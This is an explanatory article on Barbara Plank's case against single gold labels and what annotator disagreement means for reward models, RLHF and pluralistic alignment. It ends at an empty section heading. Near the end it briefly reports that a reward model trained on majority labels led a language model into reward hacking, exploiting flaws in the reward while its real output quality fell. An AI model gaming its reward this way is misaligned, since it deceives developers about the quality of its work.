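# Barbara Plank on human label variation: what her case against a single ground truth implies for preference data and AI alignment

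## Plank's case against a single correct label, 2014 to 2024

Barbara Plank is professor of AI and computational linguistics at LMU Munich. Since 2014 she has argued, with co-authors and alone, that differences in how people label the same item are often legitimate, and that researchers lose information when they resolve them by majority vote.

### Labels, gold labels and preference data

Many language-processing systems learn from examples that people have labelled. An annotator reads an item, such as a forum comment, and picks a label from a fixed list, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Because one annotator may make a mistake, projects often collect several labels per item and then reduce them to one, usually by majority aggregation, which keeps the most common label. This becomes the gold label, the one that counts as correct. Developers train a model to predict gold labels and report its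 accuracy, the share it predicts correctly. If three of five annotators call a comment toxic, the finished dataset has the same label as if all five had.

Preference data are a newer kind of annotation. An annotator sees two or more responses to the same prompt and records which is better. Developers use these records to train a reward model, which predicts how good people would judge a response to be, usually as a single number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Plank developed her argument on simpler labels, beginning with grammar.

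### Nouns, adjectives and hard cases

Part-of-speech tagging means assigning each word a grammatical category. Linguists have long studied these categories, but Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014) pointed out in *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?* that even common constructions lack an agreed analysis. For example, "social" in "Noam likes social media" can be an adjective or a noun, and "his" in "Noam likes his car" can be a determiner or a pronoun. In their view, annotation projects write guidelines that settle such cases more or less arbitrarily, and annotators then agree because they follow the guidelines.

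The three researchers left those guidelines out. Annotators with linguistics degrees tagged newspaper text, tweets and transcripts of conversation with 12 broad categories. Two annotators tagged each sentence or tweet, with 500 per type of text. They disagreed over the same pairs of categories in all three types: adjectives and nouns, pronouns and determiners, and adpositions and particles (as in "get out"). Random slips would have been scattered across the categories. The rank correlation between the patterns of disagreement, where 1 means an identical ordering, ranged from 0.64 for speech and newspapers to 0.87 for speech and tweets. A crowd of 177 lay annotators confused much the same categories. The correlation was much weaker across languages, at 0.29 between French social media and English tweets.

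A systematic disagreement can still be a systematic mistake, so Plank and colleagues also searched newspaper text for words that carried different tags in identical surroundings, and asked three linguists with doctorates whether each tag was plausible there. About 20% of the conflicting annotations were errors. Across all annotations, fewer than 2% of choices had no linguistic motivation. The researchers also showed ten of the examples to nine members of linguistics faculties, who disagreed on eight of them. Because the ten came from a pool of known conflicts, they are weak evidence of how common such cases are.

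A tag needed only some linguistic reason to count as plausible, and Plank and her co-authors expressly did not claim that the competing analyses were equally good. They also tried to train a classifier to tell errors from hard cases. It reached an F1 score (a combined measure of hits and false alarms) of about 70% for errors, and they concluded that errors were so rare that learning to detect them was "often not worthwhile". Ten years later, Plank was working on how to tell errors from hard cases.

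### Human label variation

By 2022, researchers in several fields had described the same phenomenon under different names, including hard cases, human uncertainty, perspectives and inherent disagreement. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, an EMNLP position paper, Plank (2022) proposed calling all of them human label variation (HLV), meaning plausible variation in annotation. She preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold, and often they can. In one of her examples, someone asks whether everything is OK and is told, "I'm just mad at my agent." Annotators deciding whether that means yes or no can defend more than one reading without any of them having made a mistake. An annotation error, by contrast, is a difference that comes from something like a slip of attention.

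According to the paper, variation arises because an item is ambiguous, because an annotator is unsure, because people genuinely disagree, or because several answers are correct. In a keynote the same autumn, *Is Human Label Variation Really so Bad for AI?*, Plank (2022) used a slightly different list, taken from earlier joint work: properties of the item, differences between individuals (including culture and social background), and context and attention. That last group includes attention slips, which the position paper counts as error. The inconsistency is small, but it affects the distinction between HLV and error, on which the whole definition depends. The definition uses the word "plausible" to make that distinction, and the paper offers no test for it. Plank acknowledged this and called for theoretical work on what distinguishes an error from a hard case.

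Plank wrote that a single ground truth still makes sense where annotators highly agree, such as on whether an image contains a bird, whether "learn" is a verb, or what the capital of Italy is. It often fails for questions such as whether a comment is toxic or which sense a word has. But finding out whether annotators agree on a question requires collecting several labels and looking at them before aggregating.

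In her recommendations on data, Plank asked researchers to publish each annotator's own label, without aggregation, even if only for a small part of a dataset. Other groups had independently asked for the same, and she credited them. She also wanted researchers to document how the annotation was done and release as much accompanying information as they responsibly can, such as annotators' backgrounds, how long each label took, and whether the annotator felt unsure. With the paper she published a catalogue of datasets that already kept annotators' labels separate.

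Plank sorted existing modelling methods into two groups. The first resolves variation, either by aggregating labels, which leaves room for only one view, or by discarding the items on which annotators disagree, which wastes data and, according to earlier experiments, can make models worse. The second group uses the variation. Some of its methods train directly on annotator-level labels. Others keep the gold label and add the variation as a second source of information. In one that Plank helped to develop, the model also learns to predict the soft label, the share of annotators who chose each option. She acknowledged that the evidence for this second group was thin in 2022. Training on annotator-level labels had so far shown more promise for images than for text, and nobody had compared the methods comprehensively across tasks. It was also only a hypothesis that richer labels might let developers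 use fewer items.

Plank was more critical of evaluation, because most papers that introduced methods for learning from variation still scored them against gold labels. She recommended also reporting soft measures, which compare a model's probabilities with the distribution of human labels. She pointed to work that compares predictions with individual annotators' labels or reports results separately for items with high and low agreement.

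### One item, a hundred annotators

The dispute about evaluation is easiest to follow on a single item of natural language inference, a task in which an annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels for each of 3,113 such items. They mixed in control items with near-unanimous answers and blocked annotators who got fewer than 75% of these right, so carelessness explains little of the remaining disagreement.

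A split vote among five annotators can reflect real disagreement or just too few votes, as two items relabelled by Nie and colleagues illustrate. In the first, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, which became the gold label, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral, a consensus that the original five labels had not shown. In the second, a person glides under a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. The new labels split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral, and only this item is a case of human label variation in Plank's sense. Across all the relabelled items, the new majority differed from the old gold label in 25% of those from one source dataset and 32% of those from the other. Nie and colleagues had deliberately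 picked items on which only three of five annotators agreed, so these rates do not apply to the task as a whole. As a share of the full source datasets, the changed labels are about 4% and 5%.

Suppose 100 annotators label an item, and 82 choose contradiction, 17 neutral and 1 entailment. These numbers are illustrative, but they are close to the 82, 15 and 3 for a real ChaosNLI item about cars zooming past people in a traffic jam. Plank (2024) showed that item in a keynote, *From Human Label Variation and Model Uncertainty to Error Detection (and Back)?*. Model A gives contradiction a probability of 100%, while Model B predicts 82%, 17% and 1%. Both models rank the gold label first, so both count as correct and have the same accuracy on this item.

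Total variation distance can. It adds up the absolute differences between two distributions and halves the sum:

- Model A: ½ × (|1 − 0.82| + |0 − 0.17| + |0 − 0.01|) = ½ × 0.36 = 0.18
- Model B: ½ × (0 + 0 + 0) = 0

The distance runs from 0 to 1. Model A's 0.18 is the share of the human judgements that it leaves out.

The same item also shows a problem with calibration, a common check on whether a model's confidence matches its success rate. If a model is calibrated, 90 of every 100 predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. Take a test set in which every item splits 82, 17 and 1. Model B always picks the majority label with confidence 0.82, so its accuracy is 1 and its calibration error is 0.18. Model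 A also has accuracy 1, but its confidence is always 1, so its error is 0. Calibration error therefore ranks A above B, reversing their earlier order, and B could improve its score only by moving its confidence away from the share of annotators who chose the label.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues, including Plank, raised this objection in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022). They tested it on ChaosNLI with an "oracle" that outputs the human distribution for each item. The oracle's calibration error was 0.25, against 0.14 for RoBERTa, an ordinary language model of the period. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that flattens a model's probabilities, cut RoBERTa's error to 0.03, making it look almost perfect. But its average distance from the human distribution fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer items closely matched the human distribution. The researchers proposed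 measuring calibration item by item, with total variation distance as the strictest of three measures.

The alternative needs many labels per item, which most datasets lack, and Baan and colleagues acknowledged that a single distribution for "humans" is a simplification. An even split may come from a population of undecided people or from two groups that are each quite sure. A follow-up by four of the same researchers, *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024), points out that researchers read the same probabilities in two incompatible ways, as a model's confidence that it is right and as a forecast of how people would vote. If a model spreads its probability evenly over three labels, that could mean that all three are plausible or that the model can't identify the right one. The paper recommends using the probabilities to represent human variation and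 a separate mechanism to estimate the risk of error. This narrows the 2022 objection a little. It is still reasonable to want to know when a model is wrong, but the majority label is a poor way to judge that on contested items.

### Telling variation from error

All of this assumes that the 17 and the 1 are worth predicting. A soft label counts the lone vote for entailment the same way whether the annotator had an unusual but defensible reading or clicked the wrong button.

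*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), again co-authored by Plank, introduced a procedure for separating annotation errors from human label variation. In the first round, four annotators labelled 500 items from ChaosNLI. They could choose more than one label per item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, producing 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs for each item, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A pair is self-validated if its author still accepts it, and peer-validated if at least two of the other three annotators do. The researchers defined a label as an error if none of its explanations was self-validated.

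Annotators reaffirmed 1,712 of the 1,933 pairs (88.6%), and peers accepted 1,601 (82.8%). Weber-Genzel and colleagues report self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 items (37.6%). Under their strict definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels from the first round (14.7%) were errors because they failed self-validation. The 188 items presumably include those where an annotator withdrew one explanation but kept another for the same label. Some variation remained after validation, with the average item going from 1.76 labels at the start to 1.50 after self-validation and 1.28 after peer validation.

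These error rates are far above the 2% of 2014, but the figures are hardly comparable, since the tasks differ and the ChaosNLI items were included because people had disagreed about them. A more important problem is that the procedure may count defensible labels as errors. One item pairs the premise that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each with the hypothesis that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator labelled it a contradiction, then rejected her own explanation in the second round. Two of her three peers accepted the explanation, so the label is an error by the official definition but valid by the peer standard. Annotators also made their second judgement after reading everyone else's reasons, and someone alone against three may give way without having been wrong. The researchers removed names to reduce this pressure, but annotators could still see how many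 explanations opposed their own.

They then tested how well automatic methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspect. The score is average precision, which reaches 100 when every error ranks above every valid label.

| Basis for the ranking | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 |
| GPT-3.5, judging the explanations | 17.6 |
| Datamaps (how readily a small model learns each label) | 22.8 |
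| GPT-4, judging the explanations | 31.3 |
| Votes of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators | 32.5 |
| Votes of the four VariErr annotators | 40.8 |
| Peer judgements | 46.5 |

The four annotators did better than the hundred, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues took this as a sign that a few trained annotators suffice. Part of the advantage may arise because the same four people supplied the self-judgements that defined the errors. Even peers were far from reliable. Ranking labels by the four annotators' votes and breaking ties with Datamaps did best, scoring 50.4. The model scores are now dated. GPT-4 is several generations old, and its score of 31.3 reflects how hard the task was in early 2024.

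Plank's group returned to the question in late 2025 with *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025), which had open language models write explanations for every possible label and then judge their own explanations. The models were modest error detectors, with a best score of 26.8. Surprisingly, when the researchers removed the errors that human annotators had identified in VariErr and trained small models on the rest, the small models' predictions moved further from the label distribution of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators. For one model the divergence rose from 0.170 to 0.251. Removing the errors that language models had flagged improved the small models' choice of labels, but mostly did not bring their predictions closer to the annotators' distribution than training on the unfiltered data did.

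In the same experiments, training data that gave all three labels equal weight on every item produced a divergence of 0.118, better than the experts' labels before or after cleaning. Spreading weight across labels improves the score on these contested items, so removing any label, even an erroneous one, tends to worsen it. A worse score after cleaning therefore does not necessarily mean that annotators had retracted good labels.

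Other researchers have since looked for causes of disagreement beyond variation and error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses *VariErr*'s two rounds of judgements from the same people to estimate item difficulty separately from consistent differences between annotators. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) adds the instructions as a possible cause. It repeated the text coding of 14 political science papers with 13 language models, three trained coders and 165 crowd workers. Models and people struggled with the same texts, and clarifying a vague codebook reduced disagreement among people and among the more capable models. Some apparent variation between annotators therefore comes from unclear instructions. In 2014 Plank and her co-authors had warned against using guidelines to manufacture agreement. That warning holds for "his car", where a rule only chooses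 between two sound analyses. But when a codebook fails to say what its categories mean, such a rule gives annotators information they need, and label counts alone cannot distinguish the two situations.

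## What disagreement in preference data does to reward models, 2024 to 2026

Plank's later argument about alignment relies most on *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which examined how often annotators prefer different responses to the same prompt and what reward models learn from such cases. It appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Plank is not an author, but the paper cites two 2021 papers that she co-wrote.

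### How often annotators diverge, and why

Most public preference datasets had either one annotator per pair of responses or a single aggregated label, so they could not show where annotators disagreed. Zhang and colleagues released the annotator-level labels of two existing datasets, with help from their creators. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs. They picked the better response or declared a tie, and noted whether their choice was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5, across about 12,000 pairs. The researchers converted these scores into preferences, treating a difference of 1 as slight and a larger one as significant. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement.

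A pair counts as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses in about 15% of the MultiPref test pairs and 12% of the HelpSteer2 test pairs.

To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset and reached moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

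| Cause of divergence | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
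| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes. In a typical case of verbosity, someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response is 356 words long while the other is 53. An example of an underspecified prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server"; one response describes what such a server does and the other displays a command line. Safety matters only in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from an Anthropic dataset on harmlessness.

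Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not annotation error. The table supports this loosely. In a sample of 50 to 100 pairs, a share of 20% is uncertain by roughly 8 to 11 percentage points either way. The coders also inferred the causes from the text, whereas *VariErr* asked annotators for their reasons. The last row, which covers mistakes in the responses such as false statements, combines two kinds of disagreement. An annotator who overlooked a mistake made an annotation error in Plank's sense, while one who saw it and didn't mind much had a different preference.

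The format of the task also affects which items annotators disagree about. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of responses in two ways: by scoring each response from 1 to 5, and by choosing between the two. The same two students judged each pair in both formats. Overall agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons, so the study does not support the common assumption that comparisons are more reliable. But the overlap between the items with strong disagreement in each format was only 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the same items.

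Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that disagreement depends more on task design than on the item. That may go too far, because nobody repeated the same task. With only two annotators per item, repeating identical comparisons might also have produced a different list of contested items. The finding still makes it harder to defend treating "contested" as a fixed property of a pair.

They also tried using small language models (up to 8 billion parameters) as annotators. The models mostly agreed with one another more than the students did, and the items they disagreed on were almost never the ones the students disagreed on (an overlap below 0.07).

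### Four votes and one number

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each response has a score r, and the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the gap is 0 and approaches 100% as the gap grows. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

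Suppose three of four annotators prefer A to B. Majority aggregation records only that A won, so the training loss for this pair is −ln P, where P is the reward model's probability that A is preferred. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. This pair therefore always pushes the gap wider, and only the other training pairs and the end of training limit it. If the developer keeps all four labels, the loss becomes −(¾ ln P + ¼ ln(1 − P)). The dissenting vote makes this loss lowest when P is ¾, at a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, and any wider gap increases it.

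If the annotators split two against two, the best gap is 0. It is also 0 if all four are indifferent and each tie counts as half a vote for each side. A single number per response can't distinguish these cases, even though whichever response the language model learns to give will displease half of the annotators in the first case and none in the second.

Without a tie option, indifference can also look like a preference. If four indifferent annotators pick at random, half of the time they will split three to one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotation responses range from stable preferences to answers that reflect no preference, and that the field does not yet have tools to tell where a given answer falls. On that view, some apparent human label variation in preference data comes from annotators having no preference, rather than from differing values or inattention.

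### What trained reward models do with divided pairs

Training on every label should help at least a little, since the formula then assigns a smaller gap to a three-to-one vote than to a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, once on majority labels and once on all labels, and measuring the average probability each model gave to the response it favoured. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave 0.79 when annotators agreed and 0.80 when they diverged. Training on all labels lowered these figures to 0.67 and 0.66, still almost the same. On HelpSteer2, the model trained on all labels gave slightly lower probabilities when annotators diverged (0.68) than when they agreed (0.72). Training on all labels therefore made the models less confident in general, but they hardly learned which pairs people disagree about.

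The researchers also tested whether a small gap could flag a divisive pair. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair ranks as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair from the comparison group. The standard models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, where random guessing would score 0.5. Each test set had only about 70 strongly diverging pairs, so sampling error is around 0.04 and the safest reading is that these scores are at chance level.

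Distributional reward models did better. Zhang and colleagues built two kinds. Their mean-variance model works as follows:

1. For each response, the model predicts a mean reward and a variance, which describe a bell curve of possible judgements.
2. For a pair, it subtracts one curve from the other. During training, the calculation also allows for annotators judging similar responses alike, by adding a correlation that rises with the share of ties.
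3. Fixed cut-offs divide the resulting curve into labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 means that A is slightly better, and anything above that means that A is significantly better. The same cut-offs apply to B on the negative side.
4. The area of each region is the predicted share of annotators who choose that label, and training brings these shares closer to the real ones.

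When two responses have equal means and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts about 90% ties. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts 20% ties and 23% significant preferences for each side. The first case is indifference and the second is conflict, but a single score would not distinguish them. To flag divisive pairs after training, the researchers compare the gap between the means with the two standard deviations, since a small gap with large deviations suggests conflict.

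The classification model is simpler. It predicts what share of annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5, and training matches the prediction to the actual shares. The response with the higher expected score counts as the preferred one, and a response counts as divisive if the model predicts both 1s and 5s. Training requires annotators to score each response separately, so the researchers could use only HelpSteer2.

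| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Earlier mean-variance model (2023) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| New mean-variance model | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Classification model | – | – | 0.66 | 0.65 |

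Accuracy here means agreement with each annotator's own label, so no model can score near 1 on pairs that divide people. The new mean-variance model matches Bradley-Terry on accuracy and the classification model comes close, so they provide the extra information with little loss of accuracy. The gain in spotting divided pairs is modest, though. The best model, at 0.65, still ranks the wrong pair as more divisive about one time in three. On HelpSteer2, the new mean-variance model spots divided pairs barely better than the 2023 version, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences.

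### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models to compare responses, mostly to evaluate other models. Zhang and colleagues gave such a judge the same pairs, using the prompt from a popular benchmark. The judge could name a winner or call a tie. On MultiPref, it named a winner in 73% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 74% of those on which they diverged. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 65% and 57%, but the figure for diverging pairs rose to 65% when annotators had strong preferences on both sides. When most annotators had called a tie, the judge named a winner in only 43% of pairs on MultiPref and 52% on HelpSteer2.

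If three of four people prefer a response, a judge that picks it gives the developer accurate information about most users. But judges also favour particular policies where reasonable policies differ. When annotators were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. For underspecified prompts, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to responses that asked the user what they meant, so a model trained to ask would score lower.

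The researchers then used their classification model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. On 21 of these prompts, the models differed over whether to comply, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. On six others, a model asked for clarification, and the judge preferred another response five times. The judges were models from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are dated.

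Zhang and colleagues suggest removing such prompts from general benchmarks or evaluating them separately. For training, they similarly suggest removing divisive pairs or giving them special treatment. It is strange to detect legitimate disagreement and then discard the contested items, and Plank had listed discarding them as a way to resolve variation rather than use it.

### Several reward models instead of one

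Even if a reward model learns the right gap, the next stage of training may not preserve a minority view. RLHF typically maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give the standard solution, in which the trained model produces each response in proportion to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the original model gave A and B equally often, and A's reward is higher by ln 3. With β at 1, the trained model favours A by three to one, as the annotators did. With β at 0.1, it favours A by 3^10, or about 59,000, to one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this kind of narrowing "preference collapse", which can occur even when the reward itself supports a broader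 range of responses.

Halpern and colleagues therefore train several weighted reward models and use each to train a separate language model. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the reward models that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. Four equally weighted reward models would match the three-to-one vote if three of them scored A higher. A developer could then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights.

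In principle, a fairly small set of reward models is enough to reflect how annotators' preferences are split. If we draw k annotators at random and a separate reward model copies each one perfectly, the models' estimate of the share p of all annotators who prefer A has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 reward models, the typical error is therefore at most 10 percentage points. However, nobody has perfect copies of annotators, and the researchers prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt. They also prove that dropping the reward models furthest from the population's views worsens calibration by only a limited amount.

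They train one reward model on the soft labels, then a second on the remaining error, and so on, up to eight. On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two to four reward models predicted the vote shares better than any single model that always predicts the majority's choice. That baseline is weak in one respect, since it can only predict 0% or 100% for each pair, whereas a single Bradley-Terry model can predict 75%. The stronger argument for several reward models is that each leads to a different language model, though how different is less clear. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, the responses that the first five reward models scored highest varied in tone and emphasis, but all were cautious and neutral.

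Other approaches use more information about annotators. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes methods that fit a reward model to each group of similar annotators, and methods that estimate an individual's preferences from a handful of choices. Halpern and colleagues use only vote shares, without annotators' identities. If half of the annotators prefer short answers and half prefer lists, we can't tell from the shares whether these are the same people. Many different populations would produce the same shares, so the reward models need not correspond to any real group. The method also doesn't represent indifference, because it assumes that every annotator prefers one of the two responses. For MultiPref, the researchers excluded ties.

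### Whether comparisons can reveal the variance

The same limit affects models that predict a mean and a variance. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, analyse the version that learns only from which response won. If s is the standard deviation of a response's reward and Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability, then

P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

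Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves the probabilities unchanged. A gap of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 1.48 predicts a 75% vote for A, and so does a gap of 2 with a combined standard deviation of 2.96. If the gap is 0, the formula gives 50% whatever the standard deviations are. Comparisons alone therefore do not determine the means and variances.

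This does not refute the mean-variance model of Zhang and colleagues, which also learns from ties and from the strength of preferences, information that a plain record of wins leaves out. The model's cut-offs are fixed at 0.5 and 1.5, so doubling all the means and standard deviations would change the predicted share of ties, and the extra information can therefore set the scale.

Fang and colleagues add two "anchor" labels for each individual response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgements of a response exceed the low threshold and 16% exceed the high one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. The two thresholds give two equations, and the researchers prove that these are enough to determine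 both the mean and the standard deviation.

The proof assumes that the anchors and the comparisons reflect the same underlying judgements. In the experiments on preference datasets, the anchors came from another reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges. One machine's scores probably can't show how widely people differ, especially since Dsouza and Kovatchev's small models disagreed little where the students disagreed. Human annotators could supply the anchors instead, but they would cost more.

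The reported gains are hard to interpret for the same reason. After training on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, the anchored models scored 80% to 84% on the benchmark RewardBench, against 79% for both Bradley-Terry with soft labels and the mean-variance model without anchors. But the reward model that supplied one set of anchors scores 93% there, so the gains may come just from learning from a stronger model. One anchored version trained on MultiPref did worse than Bradley-Terry on a second benchmark, scoring 58.2% against 59.3%. Fang and colleagues could check the estimated variances against known values only in simulations.

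One of their comparisons needs no anchors and is directly relevant to majority aggregation. When they used the reward models to train a language model, the Bradley-Terry model fitted to majority labels soon led to reward hacking, in which the language model exploits flaws in the reward while the real quality of its output falls. They report no such rapid decline with soft labels, which had produced smaller gaps, as in the four-annotator example.

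Fang and colleagues also used the variance to choose among candidate responses, ranking them by a low quantile of the predicted reward instead of the mean. A response that some annotators love and others dislike then ranks below one that everybody finds acceptable. This method improved the quality of the chosen responses, as measured by another single-number reward model.

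## Plank's position on alignment, 2024 to 2026

Plank came to alignment gradually, through a series of talks. In May 2024, she ended the keynote that included the traffic-jam item with a slide of topics connected to human label variation. One was "Human values and LLM alignment" (an LLM is a large language model); others included model uncertainty and decision support in law. The slide contained no argument for the connection. She closed by advising against modelling only the "mode", the most common answer.

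In August 2024 Plank gave a keynote at ACL, a leading conference in computational linguistics. In her abstract (ACL, *Keynotes*, 2024), she argued that language models had made research more homogeneous. She asked researchers to embrace variation in the inputs to models (such as dialects), in their outputs and in research itself. Human label variation falls under outputs, but the abstract doesn't mention alignment.

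Plank (2024) returned to the topic in October in *Bridging NLP & Survey Research*, a talk to survey researchers at the University of Maryland. She listed several open questions, including how human label variation relates to values, opinions and attitudes, and how much a single annotator's labels vary. She also asked when annotation should be descriptive, with annotators giving their own view, and when it should be prescriptive, with annotators applying a view set out in the guidelines. Annotators who disagree under prescriptive guidelines have probably read or applied the rule differently, whereas under descriptive ones they may simply hold different opinions.

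Plank made the link to alignment explicit in September 2025, in a sole-authored three-page position paper for the computer science conference FedCSIS. In *Human-centered LLMs for Inclusive Language Technology*, she writes that human label variation "resonates with" discussions of pluralistic alignment, the aim that AI systems reflect a range of human values and views. She recommends collecting label distributions, explanations and annotations from several perspectives, but she doesn't discuss preference data or reward models. She says more about uncertainty, arguing that if a model signals that several interpretations are plausible, users can judge its output for themselves.

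Plank's May 2026 slides, *Beyond the Standard*, are about dialects and mention human label variation only in a closing invitation to an online group. Her detailed proposals for alignment are therefore all in co-authored work.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Plank's FedCSIS paper relies on Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) for its discussion of pluralistic alignment. Their paper, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguishes three kinds of pluralism.

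- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a public considers acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers from a perspective that the user or developer has chosen, such as a particular religion or ethical theory.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of that population see nothing wrong with eating meat, so do 60% of the model's answers.

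For each kind, someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives a user may choose, or which population the model should match, and disagreement among annotators can't settle that decision. Sorensen and colleagues add that a distributional model repeats a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, and that randomness is undesirable where developers need tight control over behaviour. The scheme is still in use, for example in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

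Annotator-level preference data are most directly useful for distributional pluralism, because they record how many annotators prefer each response. Steerable pluralism also requires knowing which annotators or users hold which preferences. For Overton pluralism, a developer needs to know what the different positions are, and a vote for one response over another doesn't provide that information.

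### Variation as an end in itself

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) apply the idea to preference data in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. They take the term Selbstzweck, German for "end in itself", from Kant. The preprint dates from October 2025, and a revised version appeared in the *Findings of ACL* in July 2026.

Xu and her co-authors describe three stages in the history of language processing. In the "human-adjacent" stage, before the 1990s, experts built systems for narrow tasks and treated disagreement as noise. In the "human-aware" stage, ordinary people became users and crowd annotators, and researchers began to see variation as a signal that could improve models. The "human-centred" stage began with ChatGPT, and people now use language models for creative writing, counselling and political information. Xu and her co-authors cite a finding that about 13% of eligible voters consult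 these models on how to vote. They argue that variation should now count as an end in itself.

The paper's history is slightly oversimplified. According to its abstract, label variation came to be seen as signal rather than noise in the last decade, long after the second stage began. The paper also lists part-of-speech tagging among the tasks of the "noise" stage, although Plank found her first evidence of legitimate variation in that task in 2014.

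If variation is only a signal, a developer has no reason to keep paying for annotator-level labels that don't improve a model. Zhang and colleagues found a case close to this, in which training ordinary reward models on every label barely helped them recognise divided pairs. If reflecting human pluralism is itself an aim, the same finding is a reason to look for a better method.

The argument for intrinsic value is thin, however. Kant held that persons are ends in themselves, but it is a further step to say this of the variety of their values, and another to say it of their labels. Xu and colleagues apply the term to human pluralism in a footnote and to the preservation of label variation in their abstract. Many of their reasons also treat variation as a means. In the published abstract, for example, they add that variation is necessary for evaluating safety, because whether a model's behaviour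 does harm depends partly on who uses it and in what setting. Sorensen and colleagues offer a more direct reason, that many modern societies value the acceptance of competing views for its own sake. But one can accept this and still doubt that every difference between two labels expresses a difference in values.

### Whether different labels mean different values

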